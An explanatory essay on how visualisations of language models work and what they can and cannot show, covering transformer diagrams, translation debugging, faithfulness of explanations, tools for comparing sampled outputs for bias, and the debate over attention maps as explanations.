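# Explaining large language models through visualisation: what it can and cannot reveal about their behaviour

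## Why draw a language model, and what would make the drawing an explanation

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these programs. Visualising a language model means making a picture of its training text, the numbers it computes to make a prediction, or the answers it produces. Engineers use these pictures to look for faults, linguists use them to look for grammar in the numbers, and teachers use them to show students how the program works.

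People draw language models because they cannot read them. Secrecy is only part of the problem, since even a developer who can print every number a model computes is left with billions of unlabelled numbers. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, observe that people still cannot generally follow how a model arrives at its next token. They distinguish local explanations, which account for one output to one prompt, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal machinery that produces outputs. Researchers in both camps draw the same chain of computation.

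### From a prompt to the next token

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) draws one in full on a web page. The page runs GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, in the reader's browser and shows each step of the model's computation on whatever text the reader types.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The phrase "Data visualization empowers" becomes four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Drawing a box around each token corrects the natural assumption that the model treats every word as one unit, since it has no single unit for "empowers".

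The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2) that also encodes the token's position in the text. Nobody can see 768 dimensions at once, so the vectors are usually drawn as a two-dimensional map. A statistical procedure flattens them, keeping similar vectors close together where possible. This always distorts some distances, so two dots may be side by side on the map even though their vectors are far apart.

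The vectors pass through a stack of layers, the successive processing steps between input and prediction. The numbers a model computes at one layer and token position are its activations there. In each layer, attention mixes information from different positions, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron reworks the vector at each position separately. Cho and colleagues draw the whole stack as a flow diagram that shows the tokens' vectors moving from one component to the next, and the reader can open any component to see its arithmetic.

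Attention is the part that people draw most often, so its arithmetic matters. For every position the layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To score another position, it multiplies the current position's query by that position's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A mask blocks every position that comes later in the text, so that the model cannot use words it has yet to predict. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

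$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

Suppose a position can draw on three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √d_k. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and then divides each result by their sum, 11.11. The attention weights are therefore 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, and attention passes on the sum. The division by √d_k keeps the scores moderate, because long vectors tend to produce large ones. With scores of 20, 10 and 0, the first token's weight would be more than 0.9999.

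A drawing of this step shows the weights either as a grid of cells, darker for higher weights, or as lines between tokens, thicker for higher weights. Either kind is easy to read, but there is one drawing for every attention head. A head has one set of queries, keys and values, and a layer runs several heads side by side. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so a single prompt yields 144 grids. For a ten-token prompt, those grids hold 7,920 weights. Researchers also dispute whether a high weight means that the token mattered to the answer.

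After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A bar chart of the most likely tokens is the natural way to draw them. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities by dividing the scores before softmax. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top token's probability is 0.67 at a temperature of 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.51 at 2. Cho and colleagues note that people often describe temperature as a "creativity" control, but a reader who moves the slider on their page sees only the differences between the bars grow or shrink.

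That page shows only real numbers from a working model, and in a trial with 90 participants it taught the design better than a blog post or a video did. But a reader could understand how a transformer computes and inspect all 7,920 weights without learning why this one preferred a particular token. To explain a particular output, a picture has to leave out almost everything, and somebody has to decide what to keep.

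### What a picture is good for

*The Role of Interactive Visualization in Explaining (Large) NLP Models* (Brath, Keim and colleagues, 2023) argues that visualisation is useful when the question is open-ended. An analyst who wonders what a model is doing with a set of sentences usually cannot state that question as a mathematical problem, so no automatic procedure can answer it. She can explore an interactive display to become familiar with the model and perhaps form a hypothesis precise enough to test. Pictures also convey results to people who would never read the underlying tables. Their needs differ. A model builder looks for bugs, a specialist in medicine or law wants to know which concepts the model has picked up, and a casual user of a translation service may want to know whether it is biased.

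Brath and colleagues also judge that visualisations rarely help confirm a formal hypothesis quantitatively, and that an automatic method or plain highlighting works better for a well-defined task such as searching a text.

One example is a chart comparing the words that a language model rates most likely to complete "Jane worked as a ..." and "Jim worked as a ...". For Jane, the top words are waitress, teacher and nurse; for Jim, they are mechanic, carpenter and salesman. Anyone who sees the chart will suspect that the model ties occupations to gender, but the evidence is only two names in one sentence template. To confirm the suspicion, a researcher would have to count results across many names and sentences, which a table could show as well as a chart.

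### The case of the missing "dunkel"

A picture can be more useful when the viewer can also intervene in the model. Brath and colleagues illustrate this with *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), a tool for debugging translation models. Those models used recurrent networks, which transformers have since displaced, but their stages are similar enough to those above for the same point to apply.

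Such a model translates in five stages. An encoder turns the source words into vectors, and a decoder does the same for the part of the translation produced so far. Attention links the two, and a prediction step computes probabilities for the next word. Finally, beam search assembles the sentence by repeatedly extending a fixed number K of partial translations and keeping the best K results. Keeping several candidates, rather than only the most likely word at each step, is meant to avoid words that look good locally but lead to a poor sentence.

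Strobelt and colleagues gave a German-to-English model the sentence "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird" ("The longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets"). The model's translation ended "when it gets to the streets", omitting "dunkel" (dark). The error could have occurred at any of the five stages, and the analyst in their account goes through them in order.

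She cannot read the encoder's vector for "dunkel" directly, so the tool finds the twenty closest vectors from the training data and lists the sentences they came from. Nearly all of them contain some form of "dunkel", and she concludes that the encoder has represented the word correctly. The same search for the decoder returns sentences in which the next word is "dark", "darker" or "darkness", so the decoder also seems ready to produce the right word. The attention display links each English word to the German words it draws on. At the position after "gets", a thick line runs to "dunkel", so attention also appears to be working properly.

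In the bar chart of next-word probabilities, "to" ranks slightly ahead of "dark" at the critical position. The last display is a tree of all the partial translations that beam search kept, and "dark" does not appear in it. The analyst then clicks on "dark" in the list of candidates, which forces the search to continue from that word, and the model completes the sentence correctly. Strobelt and colleagues therefore classify the case as a search error, because the beam was too narrow and dropped the better sentence in favour of a slightly more likely word.

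The analyst tested the model by forcing the word "dark", which showed that the rest of the model could finish the sentence once that word was in place. She could not have established this by looking at the lines. The test does not quite show that the search caused the error, because the prediction step had ranked the wrong word first and could reasonably be considered the source. Strobelt and colleagues chose the search because beam search is meant to repair small local errors of this kind. They thought that a larger K would probably have kept "dark" among the candidates, but they do not report a run with a larger K. The evidence that attention was not at fault is weaker still, since it rests on a thick line and the assumption that a thick line means the step is working.

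In another of their cases, the right answer is known in advance, so a reader can check the picture against it. They trained a small model to rewrite dates in a standard format and compared "March 21, 2000" with "May 21, 2000". Both months begin with "Ma", so those two letters cannot distinguish them. When the analyst looked up the training examples closest to the model's vector at that point, she found an almost even split between March and May. The attention lines for the month digit ran to "r" and "c" in one date and to "y" in the other, which are the letters that distinguish the months. There is no comparable check for a translated sentence, and still less for a free-form answer from a chatbot.

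### A standard centred on the reader

Strobelt and colleagues designed their tool for people who already understand the parts of a translation model. *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models* (Braşoveanu and Andonie, 2022) surveys the field for a wider readership and proposes a condition for calling a visualisation explainable.

Some researchers regard visualisation as one method among several, and as especially useful because it is often combined with linguistics or statistics. They can use linguistics to name what a picture shows and statistics to estimate how far to trust it. In a grid of attention weights, for example, a dark cell between two words means little to a reader who does not know that one word is a verb and the other its object, or that the same pattern turns up in most sentences and would seldom arise by chance.

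Braşoveanu and Andonie think the end product should be an explanation in plain English. What counts as one depends on the field, and they mention medicine and law. A lawyer may have to work through local and international regulations before choosing the words of an explanation, and no drawing of a network will do this for her. The drawing can highlight the intermediate steps on which an interpretation rests, such as the components that lead to a drug's side effect or a legal point that matters in one jurisdiction, so designers often keep it minimal and select carefully what goes into it. If readers can then easily navigate the pathways of information and understand both the results and their interpretations, including where these may lead, Braşoveanu and Andonie think "it may be safe" to call the visualisation explainable.

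They add that readers should be able to understand a chart without looking anything up. They criticise the force plot in SHAP, a widely used software library that credits each part of an input with a share of the prediction. The plot shows red segments for whatever raised the prediction and blue for whatever lowered it, but it has no legend for its start and end values or for some of the markers above the segments, so newcomers have to consult the documentation. SHAP also computes each share relative to the other features in the set. Adding or removing a feature changes the remaining shares, so a red segment does not show a fixed property of a word.

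This standard rightly allows for the fact that a useful picture is a selection, and it makes the reader's understanding part of the definition, which many tool builders neglect. But a picture can meet the standard without being true. For example, a hospital system might read patients' notes and warn of a bleeding risk. The display highlights the names of two drugs that are dangerous in combination, and a doctor follows the highlighted path and agrees with it. If the warning actually depended on a stock phrase that one clinic writes on the notes of all its frail patients, the doctor now believes something false about the system, even though the display is minimal, easy to navigate and uses medical terms. She will therefore trust the system's warnings at a clinic that does not use the phrase.

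Braşoveanu and Andonie say in their survey that a good explanation should highlight the chain of reasoning behind an output, and they warn that attackers can easily fool SHAP and a similar library, LIME. But their condition for using the word "explainable" covers only what readers can navigate and understand. In a later survey, *Visualizing Large Language Models*, Braşoveanu, Scharl and colleagues point out that accuracy cannot measure the quality of a visualisation, and they call for more rigorous criteria.

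### Easy to follow and wrong

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, a program trained on human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions will produce plausible text, but nothing in how it was built ties that text to what the model did.

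Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation she takes for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she is arguably worse off than with no explanation, because she no longer has a reason to doubt the prediction.

Checking whether explanations help people in their work would not catch such cases. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented heat map that colours parts of a text. The map colours random content words when the model's output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the first kind more convincing, trust the model when they see it, and make better decisions as a result. In an experiment that measured only those decisions, the map would appear successful, even though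 everything it shows about which words mattered is false.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right fails for a related reason. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, and everyone else can only judge whether it seems plausible. Comparing the picture with the words a human annotator would have marked does not help either. An explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes, and when the model is wrong, we should not expect its reasons to match the annotator's.

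Faithfulness therefore needs tests on the model itself. One test for a heat map is to delete the words it ranks highest and see whether the output changes. But the "process" behind an output is hard to define in general, and Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rely on assumptions that their users seldom state. One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But different methods can produce the same answer. A pupil who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one and a pupil who multiplies 50 by 101 both get 5,050. Another assumption is that a model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning on them is similar, so an explanation that changes wildly between two nearly identical sentences is suspect. This assumption is more useful for rejecting a bad explanation than for confirming a good one, because a single counterexample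 is enough to reject an explanation, while confirming one would require checking an enormous range of inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers will probably never find a perfectly faithful explanation. Any explanation that people can understand is an approximation that loses information, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model does. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary with the model, the task and the kind of input.

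The trade-off appears in the formula that Atakishiyev and colleagues give for local explanations, modelled on LIME:

$$\underset{g \in \mathcal{G}}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}(f, g; \mathcal{N}_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

Here f is the model and x is the prompt. The goal is to find a simpler stand-in, g, that behaves like f on prompts similar to x, a neighbourhood written as N_x. The first term grows as g departs from f on those prompts. The second, Ω, grows with the complexity of g, and λ sets how heavily that complexity counts. A designer who wants the minimal picture that Braşoveanu and Andonie describe raises λ and accepts that g will match f less closely.

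This formula leaves out three things, and each raises a question about any picture of a language model. The first question is whether the picture is true to what the model computes, since a stand-in may match the model's outputs by another route, like the second pupil. The best evidence comes from changing something inside the model or its input and watching the output. The second is whether what the picture shows holds beyond the example drawn, since the formula doesn't cover prompts outside the neighbourhood of x. Only further examples can answer this, preferably ones that the designer did not pick. The third is whether a reader draws correct conclusions from the picture. This has to be tested with readers, because Ω measures only the mathematical complexity of g, and a function that is simple by that measure may still confuse or mislead a person.

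The answers can differ for the same picture. In the "dunkel" case, the lines and bars came straight from the model's own numbers, and forcing the word supported part of the diagnosis, so the picture is fairly true to the model. It covers one sentence in one small translation model. As for readers, Strobelt and colleagues describe what an analyst would do with the display, and two months after its release they reported about 5,500 page views and 156 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. They ran no controlled trial of whether other analysts, given the same display and sentence, would reach the same diagnosis.

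## Many answers to one prompt shown together

A chatbot shows its user one answer, but it may give a different answer if asked the same question again. A display of many possible answers is therefore the picture closest to the model's behaviour, and making one doesn't require access to the model's internals. Brath and colleagues describe inspecting outputs as shallower than other methods but usable with any model.

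### Jane, Jim and one blank

The comparison of Jane and Jim comes from Google PAIR's *What Have Language Models Learned?*, an interactive web page that Adam Pearce wrote in 2021. Researchers later used it in a teaching trial. The page runs BERT, a model Google released in 2018. BERT was trained to predict hidden words in sentences, so it can fill a gap anywhere using the words on both sides, whereas a chatbot writes text from left to right.

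To make the chart, a program gives BERT the sentences "Jane worked as a _." and "Jim worked as a _." For each sentence, BERT computes the probability that each of the more than 30,000 words, word fragments and punctuation marks in its vocabulary fills the blank. This calculation isn't random, so a second run gives the same numbers. The program then draws the most likely words as points. dzlab (2022), a blogger who rebuilt the chart with a smaller version of BERT, puts each word's probability in the "Jane" sentence on the horizontal axis and its probability in the "Jim" sentence on the vertical axis. A word equally likely in both sentences falls on the diagonal.

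Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. A word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 is as far from the diagonal as one with 0.001 and 0.0001. On linear axes, most words would crowd into one corner because only a few have a high probability. However, logarithmic axes make a tenfold difference between two very unlikely words look as important as one between two likely words.

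Such a chart can be read in two ways. The occupations that Brath and colleagues list for Jane are the words with the highest probability after her name. The text description in the chart code that Google (2021) published instead picks out words more associated with Jane than with Jim, such as nurse and secretary. A word may be near the top of Jane's list only because it is likely after any name, so the second reading is the one that bears on gender. The choice of which words to plot can also hide differences. dzlab takes the 200 most likely words for each sentence and plots only those on both lists. This leaves out any word in Jane's top 200 that is not in Jim's, even though it may be among the words that differ most between the two.

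The difference in probabilities is exact for these two sentences and this version of BERT, but its cause is less certain because a name suggests more than gender. BERT also predicts, on the same web page, that people called Elsie are older than people called Lauren, so part of the gap between Jane and Jim might come from the period their names suggest. A test with many names would therefore have to match them for the age they suggest.

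The chart also does not show whether the association is a fault. Google PAIR points out that women hold a higher percentage of the jobs that BERT associates with feminine names. A model that fills blanks in encyclopedia articles arguably should reflect this, but recruitment software that treats doctors as male by default would discriminate. BERT is also not a reliable record of the labour market. When Pearce compared its predictions for "he" and "she" in sentences set in 1908 and 2018, the gap between them shrank by about the same amount for every job. The actual changes varied by job, and accounting went from mostly male to mostly female.

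Whether a model appears biased can also depend on the test. In 2020 developers trained a version of BERT called Zari on extra sentences in which they had replaced each gendered noun with its counterpart, such as "lady" with "gentleman". Zari gives "he" and "she" equal probability for both doctors and nurses. But the developers had not swapped names, and Zari still associates masculine names with doctors almost as strongly as BERT does, which a chart of pronouns alone would not show.

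*KnowledgeVIS* (Coscia and Endert, 2024) describes a tool that compares a model's predictions for many fill-in-the-blank sentences at once. One view is a grid with a row for each predicted word and a column for each sentence. A crosshatched cell marks a word that was not among the top predictions for that sentence, so readers can see which words appear for only some sentences. The demonstrations tested 289 variations of 15 sentences, and small changes in wording often changed the predictions. PubMedBERT, a version trained on medical papers, completed sentences about "therapeutic anticoagulation" with words such as "ideal" and "imperative", but for "anticoagulation therapy", the same treatment, it predicted "costly" and "expensive". SciBERT, trained on scientific papers, gave mostly the same predictions when the key phrase changed in this way, but rephrasing the rest of the sentence changed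 its answer from "recommended" to "not". Anyone who had visualised only one phrasing would have reported a firm answer that changed under the other.

### How many answers are enough

BERT fills one blank, so a program can list every possible token. A chatbot's answer is a sequence of tokens, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens. No display could show them all, so the usual approach is to run the same prompt repeatedly and visualise the resulting answers.

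A small sample can easily miss something important. If an answer has probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that it never appears in n runs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model gives an answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 59 samples, or 299 if the model gives the answer 1% of the time. By the same formula, if a harmful answer never appears in 20 samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 14% (at the 95% confidence level).

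Comparisons between prompts are even less reliable. Suppose that a word appears in three of 20 answers to one prompt and in none of 20 answers to another. This is weak evidence of a difference, because if both prompts produced the word equally often, all three appearances would still fall in the answers to one prompt about 23% of the time. A display of a hundred words will contain several such chance differences, and readers will notice them first.

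The sampling temperature changes how likely each token is to appear. Suppose a model has two possible tokens at one step, with probabilities of 95% and 5% at a temperature of 1. At 0.8, the rarer token's probability drops to about 2.5%, and someone would need 121 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. At 0.5, it drops to less than 0.3%, and the same chance requires more than 1,000 samples. Some programs also restrict sampling to the few most likely tokens at each step, so a token outside that group will never appear there, however many samples someone draws. A display of outputs therefore describes a model at particular settings, which the caption ought to give.

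### Merging whole answers into one graph

Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. They often looked at five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt, a sample that, by the arithmetic above, is likely to miss anything rare. One researcher had asked her husband and a graduate student to help her run prompts in ChatGPT hundreds of times by hand. She had also noticed that a prompt for a story about a boy and his pet gave many different plots, but the boy was always named Joe and the pet was always a dog named Fido. She wondered whether such stories count as similar.

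Reif and colleagues built a tool called GROVE to make such repetition visible. The user writes a prompt and chooses a model, a temperature and a number of outputs. GROVE splits each output into words, or into phrases or sentences if the user prefers, and links them in order, so that each output starts as a separate chain. It then compares words across the chains and merges those that match or have similar meanings. A small auxiliary model scores the similarity of two words, and GROVE subtracts 0.05 for each position by which they differ in their sentences. By default, it merges pairs whose final score is above 0.5. Two words with a similarity of 0.6 would merge if they were one position apart (0.55) but stay separate if four apart (0.40). For very common words such as "the", GROVE compares the neighbouring words instead.

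The result is a graph that reads from left to right, with larger labels for words that occur in more outputs. The chains of words merge where the outputs agree and split where they differ. When Reif and colleagues asked a model for biographies of invented historical figures, most of the figures were named Elara, and most of the biographies followed the same sentence pattern. A user who saw only one biography would have had no reason to find it odd.

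Merging shared words lets a reader trace sentences that the model never wrote. For example, if one output reads "Elara was a botanist from Kent" and another reads "Tomas was a pilot from Wales", the merged graph also contains a path that reads "Elara was a pilot from Kent". GROVE therefore draws each real output as its own continuous line through the graph and keeps the full list of texts alongside.

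Reif and colleagues tested whether the graph helps in three online studies that asked each participant to use both the graph and a plain scrolling list. The first study showed 47 people pairs of output sets, generated from the same prompt at temperatures 0.1 apart, and asked which set was more diverse. Among the 36 who completed both conditions, accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the graph (95% confidence interval 3 to 21). In the second study, 44 people answered detailed questions about 20 outputs, such as which name occurred most often. The list did better by 5.7 points among the 26 who finished both parts. The third study asked 40 people to compare 20 outputs from each of two hidden prompts, and the list again did better, by 10 points.

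These results support using the graph for an overall impression and the list for details, as Reif and colleagues recommend. Most participants liked the idea of combining the two, but the studies did not test the combination. The first study also treated the higher-temperature set as more diverse by definition, which is doubtful. When Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, it kept answering Zeus and changed only the phrasing. People who choose the set with more varied phrasing will score well on such a test even if the answers are all the same. In the other two studies, the correct answers came from the 20 displayed outputs, so the studies measured how well people read that sample, and even a perfect reading of it can give a wrong idea of the model.

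The graph works best for short outputs with a similar structure, such as translations of one poem. Stories about Seattle generated at a temperature of 1 produced a graph too tangled to read, and adding more samples makes the tangle worse.

### Comparing groups of prompts

A graph of answers to one prompt cannot show whether the answers would change if the prompt mentioned a man instead of a woman. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking this, called TreeTracer, which extends the Jane and Jim comparison to many names and whole sentences.

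The analyst writes a prompt such as "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a" and supplies two lists of substitutes for the bracketed word, here female and male names. A database or a second language model can suggest the lists, and the analyst can edit them. In the published tests, TreeTracer used 15 substitutes from each list and sampled 15 continuations for each at a temperature of 0.8, giving 225 sentences per list. It cuts every continuation at the first full stop or similar mark and records the probability of each word.

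TreeTracer groups the sentences by grammar because so many separate branches would be unreadable. It reduces each sentence to a skeleton of grammatical labels, groups similar skeletons and, in these tests, keeps the six most common groups. A helper model then sorts the important words into categories of meaning. TreeTracer merges two words only if they have the same spelling and category and the words before them match, so a river bank stays separate from a bank that lends money. It draws the result as a branching flow diagram, with one tree for each list of names.

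The last step deals with words that sampling happened to miss. If "she" never follows "The doctor went home because" in the sample, its probability may still be well above zero. TreeTracer therefore takes each word in the combined tree, feeds the preceding text back to the model with every substitute from both lists, and reads off the word's probability directly. It averages these probabilities within each list and computes

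$$R=\frac{P_A}{P_A+P_B}$$

In a made-up example from Pelossi and colleagues, "she" has a probability of 0.80 after "nurse" and 0.60 after "receptionist", an average of 0.70. The probabilities are 0.15 after "doctor" and 0.05 after "mechanic", an average of 0.10. R is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.10), or 0.875, where 0.5 would mean no difference. This calculation largely removes random variation from sampling, but the model has to report probabilities for text that the tool supplies. R also doesn't show how large the probabilities are, since averages of 0.007 and 0.001 would give 0.875 too.

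For the graduation prompt, Pelossi and colleagues tested one of the Apertus models, a family of open models from Switzerland. The share towards female names was 48.7% for "lawyer", 40.7% for "doctor", 60.2% for "teacher" and 31.4% for "professional". They conclude that the model is fairly balanced for "lawyer" but strongly biased for "professional". However, the "professional" branch continues into "soccer player" and "musician", so the imbalance may have more to do with sport than with professional status. Each figure also averages over only 15 names from each list, so another 15 might move the figure for "lawyer" by more than the 1.3 percentage points that separate it from 50%.

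Another test gave GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, the prompt "The [nationality] person was known for". Arab nationalities often led to branches about extremism, and the word "religious" leaned 80.5% towards those nationalities. Western nationalities mostly led to generosity, science and the arts, but "Belgian" produced a link to a militant Salafist group. Because a single answer could have suggested either pattern or its opposite, it is better to compare many.

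Pelossi and colleagues also asked the largest Apertus model whether swallowing various poisons would cure an infection. The tree showed refusals, which they take as proof that the model's safety training works. Even if all 225 answers had been refusals, the true failure rate for that single wording of the question could still be about 1.3%. Pelossi and colleagues acknowledge that changing punctuation or phrasing elsewhere in a prompt can alter a model's behaviour, and that TreeTracer does not test for this.

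Pelossi and colleagues tested TreeTracer with only seven users, all computer science students. The students spent an hour with an older tool and then with TreeTracer, and rated TreeTracer 76.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, on which the average product scores 68. They found it easy to use and were surprised by the range of stereotypes it displayed. The researchers did not measure whether the students' conclusions about the models were correct.

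### Patterns that the display creates or hides

Showing many answers together requires merging some of them, and each tool's method can mislead in a different way. GROVE merges words with similar meanings, so a low threshold could put "nurse" and "doctor" in the same node and hide the contrast that a study of bias is looking for. TreeTracer keeps different spellings apart, so a model that sometimes answers "computer" and sometimes "PC" appears to have two weak preferences instead of one strong one. KnowledgeVIS colours words by categories from a dictionary database, and in one of its examples "field" and "teacher" both fall under "physical entity".

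Category labels can also add an interpretation that is not in the answers. When Pelossi and colleagues asked a model, in the role of a wife or sister, to describe an ideal chief executive, it wrote about empathy and kindness. In the role of a husband or father, it wrote more about strategy and knowledge. This contrast is in the answers, but the label "Female Stereotypes", which the helper model gave to some of the words in the first group, is that model's interpretation. Analysts can correct such labels by hand if they notice them.

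Discarding the rarer sentence structures causes a different distortion. Pelossi and colleagues try to compensate by making a node taller when many of the discarded sentences also passed through it. In their example, 50 sentences reach the word "research", but only five have a structure that the tool keeps. The tool adds up the word's probability over all 50 and divides by five. If the probability was 0.2 each time, the height comes to 2, or 200%. A tall node indicates that sentences are hidden, but its height is not a probability, even though the formula is called "global probability".

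### From outputs to causes

With enough samples and several wordings of a prompt, a display of outputs can show the range of a model's answers, roughly how often each occurs and how they change from one wording to another. For many purposes, such as checking a product before release, this is the information that matters. TreeTracer's tree contains no information about how the model produces its answers, although one of the seven students said that the tool "immediately makes you understand how the model 'thinks'".

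Pelossi and colleagues come close to the same mistake in another test. They asked GPT-2 XL where various foods are located, and its output placed sushi at the front entrance of the park and dumplings in the main hall of the school. They conclude that the model was using the grammar of the question but not its meaning. They may be right, but a model that represented sushi as food and generated a place where it might be sold could produce the same sentences, because a park entrance is a plausible place for a sushi stall and schools do serve food in halls.

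Further prompts could make one account more likely. If the model also placed "Tuesday" in the park, the food stall explanation would look weak. But two models can give the same answers with the same frequencies to every prompt and still compute them differently, like the two pupils who reach 5,050 by different methods. However many answers we sampled, we could not tell such models apart.

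## Colouring the words that are said to have mattered

To tell apart two models that give the same answers, a researcher has to find out what each one relies on. The most common way to show this is to shade the text, with darker shading on the words that supposedly mattered most to the output. If a program classifies a film review as negative, for example, "waste" might appear in dark red and most other words in white.

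The shading shows a score for each word, and there are many ways to calculate these scores. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran four common methods on one sentence from a film review, using a version of BERT that classifies reviews as positive or negative. One method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with good or bad reviews could not have told from these pictures whether she was right.

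### Two heat maps for one review

Shading words by their attention weights takes the least extra computation, because the model already computes the weights. The weights also look like shares of responsibility, since they are positive and add up to 1. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether they can be read that way.

Jain and Wallace worked mostly with recurrent networks that had a single attention step. Such a network processes a review in both directions and produces a vector for every word. Attention takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final step converts the average into a probability that the review is positive. For one review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", that probability was 1%, and the attention map highlighted "waste". Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and looked for different attention weights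 that would produce the same output. They found a set that highlighted "was" and still gave 1%. A reader who saw only the second map would attribute the low probability to "was".

They also compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The first is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. The second is the gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if the word's vector changed slightly. For IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected for random rankings. For newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, the correlation was only about 0.1.

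In a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours, the figure for IMDb rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the difference arises because a recurrent network mixes information from different words. Its vector at "waste" also contains information from the surrounding words, so a weight on that position is not a weight on that word alone. Transformers have the same problem, because every layer after the first works on vectors that attention has already mixed.

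Next, they randomly shuffled the weights for each text 100 times. The output often barely changed, even when the original weights had strongly emphasised one word. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and for many texts they found weights almost as different as the measure allows. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in those notes indicate the disease almost by themselves, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

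The experiments show that several attention maps can go with the same output, but they don't show that the original map was wrong. Suppose that, once the network has read the whole review, the vector at every position would lead the final step to classify the review as negative. Any weighted average of those vectors would then give the same result. The map would record the weights accurately but give a reader no information about why the review was classified as negative. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the trained attention step might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

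### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made that last point their main objection. The network learns the component that produces the weights together with its other parts, but Jain and Wallace overwrote that component's output separately for each text. An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average, so Jain and Wallace could adjust about 179 weights to match a single number, and it is not surprising that they succeeded. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention is one of several possible explanations of an output, so finding another does not refute it.

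Wiegreffe and Pinter began their tests by forcing all the attention weights to be equal. If performance hardly drops, the network did not need attention for that task, and experiments on its attention maps prove little either way. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the news article classifier's score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, while the diabetes classifier's fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They therefore dropped the news and newsgroup tasks from the dispute.

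They then trained the same network from eight different random starting points to see how much the maps vary when nobody is trying to change them. The maps for short sentences from film reviews stayed similar, but the maps for patients without diabetes varied considerably. This makes the very different maps that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

In the third test, they applied the trained network's weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb reviews, this model scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the recurrent network's weights. The recurrent network's weights evidently pick out words that are useful for the task. This doesn't show that the network itself relied on those words, because weights that pick out useful words would help the simpler model whatever their source.

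In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter addressed their own objection to overwriting by training a complete second network to match the first one's outputs while making its attention maps as different as possible. On IMDb, the second network scored 0.906, as well as the original, and its outputs differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. Its maps differed by 0.41 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69, which is a clear difference, though less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the second network's weights to the word-by-word model, that model's score fell to 0.700, far below its score with equal weights.

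A network can therefore make the same predictions with a rather different map, even though the ordinary map does contain information about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention may provide a plausible explanation, but that people who want the one faithful explanation should be cautious about relying on it. I put more weight on the fourth test than they do, because it produces a working network whose map would mislead a reader about which words are useful.

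*The elephant in the interpretability room*, published a year later, asked why anyone should use attention to score input words when other methods exist for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

### A high weight on a short vector

Attention passes on vectors, and a weight is only half of what determines how much each one contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the output of one head at position i as

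$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j)$$

Here α is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, and f(x) is position j's value vector after the head's final matrix multiplication. A position with a low weight can contribute more than one with a high weight if its vector is much longer.

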